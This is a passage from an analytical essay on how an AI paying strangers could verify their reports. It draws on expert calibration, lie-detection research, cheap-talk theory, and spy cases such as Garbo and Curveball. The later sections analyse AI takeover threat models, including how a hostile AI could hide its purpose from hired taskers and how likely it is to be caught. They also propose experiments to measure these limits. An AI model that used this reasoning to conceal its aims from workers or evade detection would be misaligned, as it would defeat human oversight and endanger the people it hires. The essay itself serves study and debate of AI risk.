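The evidence suggests that such weights improve forecasts, but it is weaker than it looks. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison by Cooke and Goossens across 45 studies. Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of them, and in 27 they also beat the single best expert. But the comparison used Cooke's own score on the same seed questions that had set the weights, so an expert's lucky answers raised both his weight and the panel's score. Colson and Cooke (2017) later set the weights on some seed questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted panels still usually did better than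 the unweighted ones, but by a smaller margin.

Ten questions are also very few. Bolger and Rowe, whom the 2020 comparison cites, calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested Cooke's weights with language models as the experts, answering exam questions. Accuracy was 85.9 per cent with five seed questions per subject and 87.4 per cent with fifty. With five, a simpler set of weights that ignored the subject did slightly better. So the method is good at exposing someone who is wildly overconfident, like the bluffer in the table, but poor at ranking people who are all fairly competent.

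Many farmers would find the three figures strange. The AI could instead name ten wells, half of which ran dry last summer, and ask which ones did. Someone who tosses a coin for each well has about a 5 per cent chance of getting at least eight right, while a farmer who is right 80 per cent of the time has a 68 per cent chance. Requiring eight correct answers would cut the ratio of bluffers to knowledgeable people by a factor of 12, compared with only 4.5 for the written test in the earlier example.

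Interview questions can expose a bluffer only if the answers are not public, since a bluffer can use a chatbot to look up facts such as the district's average rainfall. The AI can first test each question on its own model and discard any that the model answers correctly. Questions about particular farms, whose answers come from pump records, are more likely to pass this test.

### Can questioning expose a lie?

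The AI can also question the farmer closely about his own experience. It can ask when he first noticed the taste, which well it was and who else was there, and ask about the same points again a week later.

People are bad at judging whether the answers are honest. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) summarises decades of research in which people tended to believe what they heard, and police officers did not detect lies significantly better than anyone else. Accuracy rises to around 70 per cent when people use structured methods. In one method, the interviewer holds back evidence until the speaker has committed to a story. For example, an AI with a satellite picture of the farm might ask where the pump house stands before mentioning the picture.

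*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 3,653 computer models that judged from words alone whether a person was lying. With equal numbers of lies and true statements, average accuracy was 74.4 per cent. Large language models did about one percentage point worse than simple statistical models, perhaps because researchers mostly prompted them instead of training them for the task. Smaller language models did 3.5 points better than the simple statistical models. The search for studies ended in March 2025, so the pooled figure does not cover the newest systems.

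Probing for detail helps less than one might expect. Loconte and colleagues report that counting checkable details alone separates lies from truth with about 60 per cent accuracy. Accuracy is 71 per cent in interviews that make lying more mentally demanding, for instance by asking for the story in reverse order, compared with 56 per cent in ordinary interviews. But a liar who reads answers from a chatbot avoids much of that effort and can also ask it for details.

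An accuracy of 74 per cent is too low to decide who gets paid. Suppose a fifth of 100 visitors invent their accounts, and a classifier judges 74 per cent of both true and invented accounts correctly. It will flag about 15 invented accounts and 21 true ones, so most of the accounts it flags are true. If the AI pays $20 a report but nothing for flagged accounts, an honest visitor collects $14.80 on average for a trip that costs him $15. Honest visitors would stop making the trip, while a faker with no costs would still average $5.20 a report.

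The real figure for farmers and visitors would probably be lower still. In Loconte and colleagues' analysis, testing a model on new data lowered its accuracy by nearly five percentage points on average, and some earlier models fell to chance when applied to a different kind of lie. More than four-fifths of the reports used English texts, and many concerned fake reviews. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) cites work by Miah and colleagues in which accuracy was barely above chance for hotel reviews and opinions about friends but nearly 80 per cent for court testimony.

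A sensible liar also tells the truth most of the time. When people hid lies inside mostly true accounts, the best model in *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) was right 64 per cent of the time. Liars can also get help from a language model. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) found that one was very good at rewording lies so that a lie-detecting program classified them as true.

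*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) separated lying from being wrong, so that a lie could be factually correct and an honest statement false. Models that had done well on other data then did little better than chance. Language models mostly answered "truthful", and their explanations relied on whether a statement was factually correct. If an AI looking for local knowledge judges the farmer this way, it will believe him when he repeats what it already thinks and doubt the new information it is paying him for.

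### Interviews conducted by an AI

Researchers have used AI to interview people with professional knowledge. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) reports 246 completed interviews with employees about their use of language models at work. The system estimated each person's expertise during the interview and adapted its 15 follow-up questions to match. *Modular AI-Powered Interviewer with Dynamic Question Generation and Expertise Profiling* (Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, which participants rated 4.45 on average for satisfaction and 4.33 for engagement.

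People can enjoy an interview in which they bluff, so these scores don't show that the answers were true. Adapting questions to a person's apparent expertise could even help a bluffer, because someone who opens with a few technical words gets technical questions and can pick up vocabulary from them for his next answer. An AI principal would do better to set some questions in advance and ask them of everyone, however expert the person sounds.

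*AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) describes two studies in which participants spoke to an AI interviewer on their own devices, in a language of their choice, without a researcher present. It warns that an AI may ask shallow follow-up questions, misunderstand answers, or leave relevant details out of its summaries. The choice of language may matter most for the well survey, because a farmer who can speak his own dialect needs no visitor to translate. The AI can then do without one person who might invent the conversation.

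But the person on the phone may also be reading answers from a screen. Companies such as Cluely have sold software that listens to a call and suggests answers in real time. Long pauses are weak evidence of coaching, because an honest farmer also stops to think. The AI can get better evidence by asking about things the software cannot know. It might have the farmer point his phone at the well and explain why the rope is worn on one side, then ask about something the explanation implies, such as where the mark should be on the pulley.

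### The farmer who wants a grant

Testing a farmer's knowledge and looking for signs of bluffing don't help if he really can predict which wells will fail but says whatever suits him. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied how much an informed person will reveal when lying carries no penalty and nobody can check what they say. They found that honest communication is possible if the two sides' interests are close enough, but it has to be vague, and it gets vaguer as their interests diverge.

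Suppose the farmer knows his well's risk of failing, and that beforehand every figure from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely. The AI recommends an amount of aid on a scale from 0 to 100 and wants it to match the risk exactly. The farmer wants 10 points more. Each one's loss grows with the square of the distance between the aid and the amount they want.

The AI can't rely on exact figures from a farmer who wants 10 points more aid than his risk. If the AI believed his figures, a farmer with a risk of 40 would say 50, and if it subtracted 10 from every figure, he would say 60. But he has reason to answer truthfully if the AI asks only whether his risk is "low", meaning below 30, or "high". The AI responds to "low" with 15 points of aid and to "high" with 65, the middle of each range. A farmer whose risk is 20 wants 30 points, so he says "low", which leaves him 15 points short, rather than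 "high", which would give him 35 too many. A farmer whose risk is exactly 30 wants 40 points, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so the cutoff is 30.

If the farmer wants b more than the AI on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest number of ranges that honest talk can distinguish is the largest whole number N for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1

| How much more aid the farmer wants | Ranges he can honestly distinguish |
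|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 |
| 5 points | 3 (0–13, 13–47 and 47–100) |
| 10 points | 2 (0–30 and 30–100) |
| 25 points or more | 1, so his answer carries no information |

These are the best cases. There is always another equilibrium in which the AI ignores the farmer, so he has no reason to say anything useful. The model also assumes that he wants only a limited amount of aid. A farmer who always wants the biggest grant would say "high" whatever the risk, and the AI would learn nothing from him.

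The AI can therefore gain more from bringing the farmers' interests closer to its own than from asking for a more precise answer. It could tell farmers, truthfully, that the survey does not decide who gets a grant. It could also ask for comparisons, since a farmer who hopes for money has reason to exaggerate the danger to both his wells but usually not to reverse their order. "Which of your wells will fail first?" is a safer question than "How likely is this one to fail?", unless the grant covers only one of them.

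### Advice that nobody can judge afterwards

A seller of advice can also exploit what he knows when the buyer can't check the advice. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, used the term "credence" qualities for those that a buyer can't cheaply judge even after the purchase. For example, a patient whose appendix has been removed feels the same afterwards whether or not it was diseased.

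Suppose a well driller tells the AI that a well needs to go 20 metres deeper. The AI pays him to do the work, and the well gives water all summer, but it might have done so without the extra depth. If the driller lied, the AI can't tell from the result, because nobody can now observe how the well would have performed at its old depth.

Darby and Karni noted that sellers often supply diagnosis and repair together because it is cheaper than supplying them separately. Doing both also tempts sellers to find faults. An AI could pay one driller $100 to inspect the well after telling him he won't get the contract, though in a small district he may still find faults that give the other driller work, expecting him to return the favour.

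Where a farm has a second source of water, the AI can also test a driller's advice by ignoring some of it. If the driller says 20 such wells need deepening, the AI might pick five at random and leave them alone. If all five are still giving water in September, the driller was probably overselling. Five is a small sample, though, and in a wet year even honest advice would look wrong.

### Letting the farmer show what he knows

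The farmer may be honest and still fail an interview. If his skill is tacit, in Polanyi's sense, "it tastes tired" may be the best explanation he can give, and a transcript can't convey the taste he means. Asking him twenty more questions could make matters worse, since he may start giving reasons that sound right, and the AI could mistake these for his method.

It is better to let the farmer use the skill and watch the result. A visitor could fill ten cups from five wells, two from each, shuffle them, and ask the farmer to sort them into pairs. Someone who can't taste any difference has one chance in 945 of pairing them all correctly. To score the test, the AI doesn't need to understand well water, only to know which cups came from which well. Passing the test shows that the farmer can tell the waters apart, but not that the difference has anything to do with wells running dry.

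To tell whether a farmer knows or is bluffing, the AI needs him to make a prediction. Suppose there are 40 wells near him, and ten will fail this summer. In May he names the five he expects to fail first. Someone who picks five at random has about a 9 per cent chance of naming at least three that fail, and a 1 per cent chance of naming at least four. Four correct answers are therefore strong evidence that this farmer knows something. But if the AI asks 100 farmers and picks the one with the best score, that score is weaker evidence, because about one of the 100 would do as well even if they were all guessing.

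Random guessing is also too easy a standard. Anyone with a list of depths could name the five shallowest wells. If three of those five fail, a farmer who correctly names four failing wells has added little. The AI should write down its own five picks before it hears the farmer's, and pay most attention to the wells on which they disagree.

The result will come too late for this summer, but faster tests can give the AI some evidence. The farmer could predict which of two wells will refill sooner after an hour's pumping, and a visitor could time them the next morning. He might pass and still be bad at forecasting a whole summer, but someone who fails probably doesn't know the wells.

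Asking someone to correct a plan can bring out knowledge that other questions miss. The AI might send the farmer its proposed route for a water tanker and ask what is wrong with it. He may never have thought to mention that the bridge on the north road floods, because no question was about bridges, but he will notice that the route crosses it. The AI can also include a mistake it already knows about, such as a stop at a well whose owner filled it in last year. A bluffer is likely to approve the route or make only a vague objection.

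The AI can then try to work out the farmer's rule. If he ranks 50 wells, it can compare his ranking with their depth, salt content and soil, and may find a pattern he could not have described. The pattern may be a mistake he makes consistently, so the AI needs to test it the same way, against wells that actually fail.

People have to fill the cups, time the pumps and see which wells run dry, so the AI can check the farmer's skill only as well as it can check those people.

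### Three sources that nobody could check

Intelligence services buy information from people in places they can't visit, and often they can't confirm it. Some of their worst failures involved sources who passed the tests the services thought to apply.

After the Second World War, American intelligence found it hard to get behind the Iron Curtain, so it turned to exile groups that said they had networks at home. *Early Cold War intelligence paper mills* (2024) describes one of them, the Association of Hungarian Veterans. The association had some good sources at first, but it lost most of them, and communist security services infiltrated it. It became a "paper mill", a group that produced intelligence reports without the sources to support them. The good early sources may have made the later reports more dangerous, because a buyer who had checked the group once had reason to keep trusting it.

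The CIA had an internal paper on mills and fabrication by February 1952, but the Americans did not cut the groups off until the middle of the decade. They took over the good sources and set up a source registry to keep the problem from happening again. A registry can show that one seller is supplying several agencies, which might otherwise treat each other's copies as confirmation. An AI could keep similar records of who supplied each report. Once a visitor has led it to a knowledgeable farmer, it can also phone the farmer directly.

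Juan Pujol, the Spaniard whom the British codenamed Garbo, was not exposed while his lies still mattered. MI5's *Agent GARBO* describes how he persuaded German intelligence in 1941 to send him to England as a spy, but went to Lisbon instead and wrote his reports from a guidebook, reference works and magazines. He once wrote that men in Glasgow would "do anything for a litre of wine". Anyone who knew the city's drinking habits would have been suspicious, but his German controllers apparently didn't know them.

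Once Pujol was working for the British, he and his MI5 case officer, Tomás Harris, invented a network of 27 sub-agents with full life stories. They sent the Germans 315 letters averaging 2,000 words. When the Germans wanted news of the Isle of Wight, Pujol and Harris reported that one of the sub-agents had made a dangerous secret trip there. Harris thought the story read like a spy novel, but the Germans believed it and thought more highly of the agent afterwards. MI5 reports that German intelligence in Spain received so much from the network that it stopped trying to get other spies into Britain. That removed the reports that could have contradicted Pujol's.

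The Germans were able to check some of his reports against events, and found them accurate. In 1942 he sent them an accurate account of a convoy leaving the Clyde. The letter was postmarked before the Allied landings in North Africa but arrived too late to be of use. The Germans told him they were sorry about the delay and called his latest reports "magnificent". They were judging him only on accuracy, and the British could safely give them accurate information once the landings had begun. An AI that tests the farmer on his predictions should therefore give credit only for those that reach it in time to act on.

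Three days after the Normandy landings in June 1944, Garbo reported that they were a diversion and that the main attack would come at the Pas de Calais. The Germans kept 21 divisions there through July and August. No attack came, yet at the end of July he learned that he had won the Iron Cross. Because he hadn't given a date for the attack, the Germans could still believe after each quiet week that it was coming. The AI should therefore require the farmer to give a month as well as the names of his five wells.

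The Iraqi engineer known as Curveball had real technical knowledge, which made him harder to catch. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. According to the *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, a US inquiry that reported in 2005, a US defence agency circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The agency saw itself as a "conduit" and did not try to check him. The Germans refused the CIA's requests to question him.

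CIA analysts believed Curveball largely because his descriptions were detailed and technically sound. American contractors replicated the design he described, and it worked. Seed questions about engineering would probably have made the CIA trust him more. But the design could work even if no one in Iraq had built it, and he could have known how such a factory would operate without having seen one.

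Some evidence contradicted him. By 2001, two foreign services had pointed out that images of one site showed a wall across the path his trailers supposedly took. The analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. They could have explained away almost any image this way. Another service warned in April 2002 that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it still believed much of what he said. One CIA officer noticed that he had become less helpful once he no longer needed help resettling.

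The volume of his reports also hid how few sources there were. The official estimate of October 2002 attributed its claim about mobile factories to several people, but all of them except him had supplied only one report each. The defence agency had already issued a notice that one of these other sources was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report, which kept circulating.

Accounts differ on what Curveball claimed. German officials told the Los Angeles Times (*How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*) that he never said he had made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them, and that the Americans had exaggerated. The WMD Commission mentions a claim that he had been present at an accident with biological agents that killed several colleagues. An AI that keeps recordings of its sources can at least settle disputes about what they said, provided it listens to the recordings again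 before it acts.

Some people inside the CIA doubted Curveball before Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, used Curveball's claims at the United Nations in February 2003. John McLaughlin, then the agency's deputy director, maintains that nobody told him the source was probably a fabricator. After the invasion, coalition forces captured two trailers. Officials showed Curveball photographs of them, and he pointed out parts that he said resembled those in the factories he had described. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004, more than a year after the war began.

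## How far do these failures limit an AI that works through hired people?

The informant Curveball misled a government that had satellites and trained analysts. An AI principal that knows a place only through hired strangers should be easier to fool. People who disagree about whether an AI could take over the world also disagree about how much needing people would limit it.

### People and slow contact with the world

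In the talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), Maciej Cegłowski argued that having to work through people would limit an AI. He said that Stephen Hawking could study his cat's behaviour for years and still fail to talk it into its carrier. A new AI would have a similar problem, he argued, because it would sit on a server and "have to talk to people to get what it wants".

Cegłowski never considers an AI that pays people. Unlike a cat being put into a carrier, a person can agree to do what the AI wants for $20. Most of the failures described so far begin after the person has agreed.

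He also argued that an AI learning from the real world can observe events only as fast as they happen, and that at first it can learn only from people, who are slow. Another of his arguments was that intelligence is spread across a civilisation, so Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to start making chips again. Money solves part of this, because an AI that can pay people isn't stranded, and it can have 100 visitors measure 100 wells on the same day. But it still can't learn in May which wells will have run dry by October, however many visitors it hires.

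The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the point about slow learning in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay mainly about how fast AI will change the economy. A program can master chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last. Much of what organisations know is also tacit, so AI may have to learn separately in each industry, or even in each organisation. It will probably have to experiment on people to discover anything new about them, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will let such experiments multiply quickly.

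Some of these limits would constrain a hostile AI less than they constrain a carmaker. A carmaker goes slowly because crashes hurt people and lead to lawsuits. An AI that didn't care about the harm would only have to worry about somebody stopping it. A lack of tacit knowledge would hold it back whatever its motives, unless it could buy that knowledge from the people who have it.

Public sceptics of AI risk seldom argue from physical limits. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a map of speakers' arguments about AI risk, ten speakers argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and only two argued that physical and infrastructural constraints would prevent a fast takeover.

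### Help that an AI could buy or win

Eliezer Yudkowsky takes the opposite view in *AGI Ruin* (2022), arguing that a sufficiently powerful AI with even a modest channel for influencing the world could soon do without human infrastructure. In his example, the AI bribes or persuades someone to do one piece of physical work, and that person has no idea they are dealing with an AI. He doesn't discuss whether the person would do the work properly.

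The omission matters less to Yudkowsky's argument than it would to the well survey, because his AI needs people only briefly. If a hired person does a job correctly nine times out of ten, a plan with one such job usually succeeds. But he also describes an AI "smart enough to treat humans as manipulable machinery", and a worker who can take the money and invent the result is less reliable than that phrase implies.

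Yudkowsky adds that a much smarter mind would need less evidence than people do. He accepts that each bit of information the mind couldn't predict can rule out at most half of the possibilities, weighted by probability. This limit lets us calculate how much information is lost when answers are unreliable.

Suppose one of 1,000 valves in the district's irrigation pipes is faulty, and the AI has no idea which. Ten reliable yes-or-no answers are enough to find it, because each can halve the list. An answer that is right 90 per cent of the time carries only

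1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits

The AI then needs at least 19 answers to be nearly certain. Greater intelligence can't reduce that number unless it gives the AI a reason to suspect some valves more than others. But 19 answers at $20 each cost only $380, so if the workers' mistakes are independent, their unreliability makes the search more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky reached a conclusion like Yudkowsky's without assuming that AIs are cleverer than people. According to *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined*, a response to his essay, he compared disembodied AIs to skilled humans on another planet who attack civilisation using only the internet. If such AIs were about as numerous as humanity and wanted to disempower it, he wrote, "we've got a civilization-level problem". Wiblin and Harris (2023) interviewed him at length about the same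 possibility in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*.

*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* objects that Karnofsky assumes the AIs can coordinate smoothly across their whole population. It also doubts that people would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new AI workers within a year, but finds his conclusion plausible even with fewer.

The attackers Karnofsky imagines on another planet would have all the problems an AI principal has with hired people. Their numbers would help with supervision, since one attacker could follow each hired person's work all day. Numbers would not help much with missing facts, because a million copies of an AI that read the same invented report would still have only that report to go on.

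The forecasters at the AI Futures Project replied directly to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They predict that within two to ten years AI will begin a cycle of improving itself, and that the resulting models will make calculations about what AI can't do "moot". In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), advocates of fast change similarly expect very capable systems to learn on the job and remove the obstacles to their own adoption.

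An AI that can't see the district gets its feedback through the people it is trying to assess, so it depends on them to learn on the job. A better model would certainly ask better questions, and it might infer more from a satellite picture, but it would still need that feedback. Sensors or robots could end this dependence, but unless they are already there, somebody has to install the first ones.

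### Twenty reports, each right 90 per cent of the time

Small errors can ruin a plan that depends on many reports. Suppose a plan needs 20 yes-or-no facts about the district, and each report is right 90 per cent of the time. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent.

The AI can buy three independent reports on each fact and accept the majority answer. That answer is right if all three reports are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of

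0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

The chance of getting all 20 facts right rises to 0.972²⁰, or about 57 per cent. The table shows what further reports would add.

| Reports on each fact | Cost at $20 a report | Errors are independent | Half the errors are shared | All errors are shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | $1,200 | 57% | 31% | 12% |
| 5 | $2,000 | 84% | 35% | 12% |
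| 7 | $2,800 | 95% | 36% | 12% |

If errors are independent, the AI can buy almost any level of accuracy. It can also save money by sending two visitors first and a third only if they disagree, which costs about $872 and gives the same result as three reports.

Errors are shared when the visitors all ask the same misinformed neighbour, misread the same question, or paste in answers from the same chatbot. If every error is shared, extra reports don't help. In the column where half are shared, each fact has a one-in-20 chance of misleading every visitor, and the visitors' other mistakes are independent. The AI then can't do better than 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, however many visitors it pays. It would gain more from a different kind of evidence, such as an electricity meter, than from a fourth visitor.

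The 90 per cent figure may also be wrong. The AI would have to estimate it from questions it can check, and workers may do worse on those it can't. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed very accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had used information that it wouldn't have when a prediction would be useful. If reports are right only 80 per cent of the time, three reports for each fact give the AI an 11 per cent chance of getting all 20 facts right, even if errors are independent.

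The AI also adds errors of its own. Zhu and Cai cite a test in which a system that sometimes completed customer-service tasks could be much less reliable when it had to succeed every time. If the AI handles each fact correctly 95 per cent of the time, the 57 per cent in the table falls to about 20 per cent.

All these figures are for a plan that a single false report would ruin, but plans can often tolerate some errors. A water tanker's route, for example, can include a few spare stops. If the plan can survive any two false answers among the 20, it has a 68 per cent chance of success with one report on each fact, and a 98 per cent chance with three if their errors are independent. Adding spare capacity can therefore cost less than checking.

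Errors also have to stay hidden to accumulate. Suppose the plan has 20 steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, and the AI learns immediately when one fails. It can repeat the failed step, so it should finish in about 22 attempts. A parcel that doesn't arrive causes this kind of delay, but an invented report stays hidden, so the AI doesn't know to repeat the step.

Yudkowsky argues that people will have only one chance to make a dangerously powerful AI safe. He also points out that its builders couldn't fail at a very drastic task a thousand times in training, "because people will notice". A hostile AI that depends on hired people seems to face a similar limit with some plans, since a failure could alert people and rule out a second attempt. But when an odd job goes wrong, most people won't suspect a larger plan, so the AI may be able to try again.

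### Firms, armies and criminal groups

Unreliable workers don't make large undertakings impossible. People have always worked through others who shirk, lie and make mistakes, yet companies finish large buildings and armies win wars, so a few false reports can't usually be fatal. Criminal groups also manage to operate, though their members have little reason to be honest.

But these organisations have ways of dealing with unreliable people that an AI hiring strangers mostly lacks, since it knows its visitor only by a username and can do little more than withhold the $20 fee. A building firm can take a supplier to court, ask his previous customers about him, and send a manager to look at the concrete. An army puts officers beside its soldiers and can punish those who desert. Criminal groups can't use the courts, so they depend more on family ties, long acquaintance and fear.

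An AI could get some of this protection by hiring an established firm. If the AI has a human owner, the owner can sign the contract and sue when the firm breaks it. The protection lasts only while the firm and the courts are willing to deal with the AI or its owner, so it is much more useful for open, lawful work than for secret or illegal work.

Institutions also seem to matter for whole countries. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites Ding's argument that earlier technological revolutions shifted the balance between great powers towards the countries whose institutions could spread a technology through the economy, which weren't necessarily those that invented it. If that holds for AI, a system without organisations behind it may achieve less than its intelligence suggests. Advocates of fast change would reply that no earlier technology could build organisations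 for itself.

Unlike most human managers, an AI can read every report and order a duplicate whenever it has a doubt. How long checking takes depends on what is being checked. If 20 questions have to be answered in order and each takes a two-day visit, the plan takes 40 days. Sending two visitors at once, and a third when they disagree, adds about a week. Sending three at once adds expense but no time. By contrast, testing a forecast of which wells will fail takes a whole summer, and a worker needs several jobs to build up a record. An AI in a hurry would have to do without these slower checks, which suit local expertise best.

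People who help an AI because they share its aims may be more useful to it than people who help for pay, since they have less reason to cheat. A chain of audits needs only a few trustworthy people at the top, so a small number of sincere helpers could make a large number of paid strangers more reliable.

The AI would have to judge a helper's sincerity from his messages, and it could be fooled, as German intelligence was by Garbo, a double agent working for Britain. Even a sincere helper who badly wants a plan to work may overlook signs that it is failing, or report what he thinks the AI wants to hear, as Putin's informants did out of fear.

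### Checking against concealment

The failures discussed so far involve an AI that has no reason to hide what it is doing, but the AI in takeover stories usually has one. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers crimes committed through hired people, whom he calls taskers. He argues that an AI that hires taskers gains the physical abilities and senses of a human being, and that the taskers may not know they are taking part in a crime. But the AI gains those abilities only if the taskers do what it asks and report truthfully, and hiding the purpose makes both harder to ensure.

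Each extra person who checks the work might also become suspicious. Suppose every hired person has a 2 per cent chance of reporting the work to somebody who then stops it. The chance that at least one does so is 33 per cent with 20 people, 70 per cent with 60 (enough to assign three people to each of 20 facts), and 94 per cent with 140 (enough to assign seven).

For a hidden plan, the AI needs all 20 facts to be right and nobody to raise the alarm. If errors are independent, the chance of both is 8 per cent with one report on each fact, 17 per cent with three, and 6 per cent with seven. A hidden plan therefore benefits much less from duplicate reports than an open one, for which seven reports on each fact gave a 95 per cent chance of getting all 20 right.

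The result depends heavily on the 2 per cent figure, which is invented. If only one person in 1,000 would raise the alarm, the 6 per cent would become 82 per cent. Someone paid $20 to measure a well has little reason to wonder about the job, and is even less likely to know whom to tell. A marketplace or payment company could also become suspicious, because it can see many jobs from one account while each worker sees only his own.

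Using the same few workers repeatedly would expose the plan to fewer people, but each of them would learn more about it. A worker who has done 40 jobs for the AI may work out what they have in common. The prospect of future pay gives such a worker a reason to do honest work, but also a reason to keep quiet about any suspicions. Long relationships therefore don't clearly favour either the AI or the people trying to detect it.

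Dividing a task so that nobody can see its purpose causes a different problem, because workers who don't know what matters can't point out relevant facts that nobody thought to ask about. Hayek's man on the spot is valuable partly because he notices such facts. A visitor who knows that the survey is meant to predict summer failures might mention that the pump had been running all morning, which temporarily lowers the water. If he was told only to drop a tape down a hole, he will write down the figure and leave, and the AI will draw the wrong conclusion from an honest and accurate report.

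An auditor who doesn't know what a number is for has the same difficulty. He can check that the number is correct, but he can't judge whether it was the right thing to measure. The Stockholm baristas could object to the eggs because they knew the café was supposed to cook them.

Secrecy also makes the pool of applicants worse, because careful people are even more likely to suspect fraud when an employer won't explain the work.

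Krook compares the AI to the mastermind in a heist film, who is sometimes the only character who knows the whole plan. He notes that in almost all such films the original plan fails and the mastermind has to think of another. Films aren't evidence about crime, but the comparison does show that when workers don't know the plan, only the mastermind can repair it. An AI principal would have to do so from the workers' own reports of what went wrong.

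The law could make concealment harder. A tasker's criminal liability probably depends on what he knew, so Krook fears that nobody would be responsible for some crimes organised by an AI. He proposes strict liability, which doesn't require a guilty mind, for users and taskers when the risks are common knowledge. Hired people would then have more reason to ask what a job is for. Cautious people might also turn down harmless jobs they didn't fully understand, which would make hiring harder for honest AI principals.

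### What would change the balance

Existing evidence doesn't settle how much unreliable people would restrain a very capable AI. Zhu and Cai found that new ways for AI systems to act have appeared faster than researchers have gathered evidence that anyone can independently verify the results. The best-known AI employers, Luna and the AI Village agents, failed partly through their own mistakes, so they show little about what a more competent AI could get from the same workers. Thought experiments are limited too because, as *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out, a technology's social effects emerge from complex interactions with people and are hard to predict from the technology's own logic.

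A harmless version of the well survey would provide better evidence. Researchers could put sensors in 100 wells without telling the AI, give it a budget, and let it hire strangers to find out the depths and predict which wells will fail. Repeating the survey with successive models, at the same rates of pay, would show whether better models get better results from the people they hire. If the errors fell until the AI's information about the district was nearly as accurate as the sensors', Narayanan and Kapoor's side would have less reason to treat local knowledge as a lasting limit. If the depths improved but the forecasts did not, the limit would be knowledge that nobody can check in time. If neither improved, Yudkowsky and the AI Futures Project would have to explain why greater intelligence hadn't helped with a simple job.

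The researchers should also measure how often two visitors to the same farm make the same mistake. If shared mistakes are rare, an AI can work around most unreliable workers by paying for more reports. If they are common, and stay common when the AI chooses its visitors and questions more carefully, even a rich AI would soon stop gaining from extra reports.

The argument about concealment needs a separate experiment, because the well survey involves no secrecy. Researchers could offer people harmless jobs with no stated purpose and record how many refuse, ask for an explanation, or complain to the marketplace. They could give other people the same jobs with a full explanation and compare the quality of the work. If hardly anyone asks and the work is just as good, secrecy hinders an AI very little. If many people ask, or the unexplained jobs produce many more useless reports, an AI that hides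 its purpose will struggle to use the checks that make hired people reliable.
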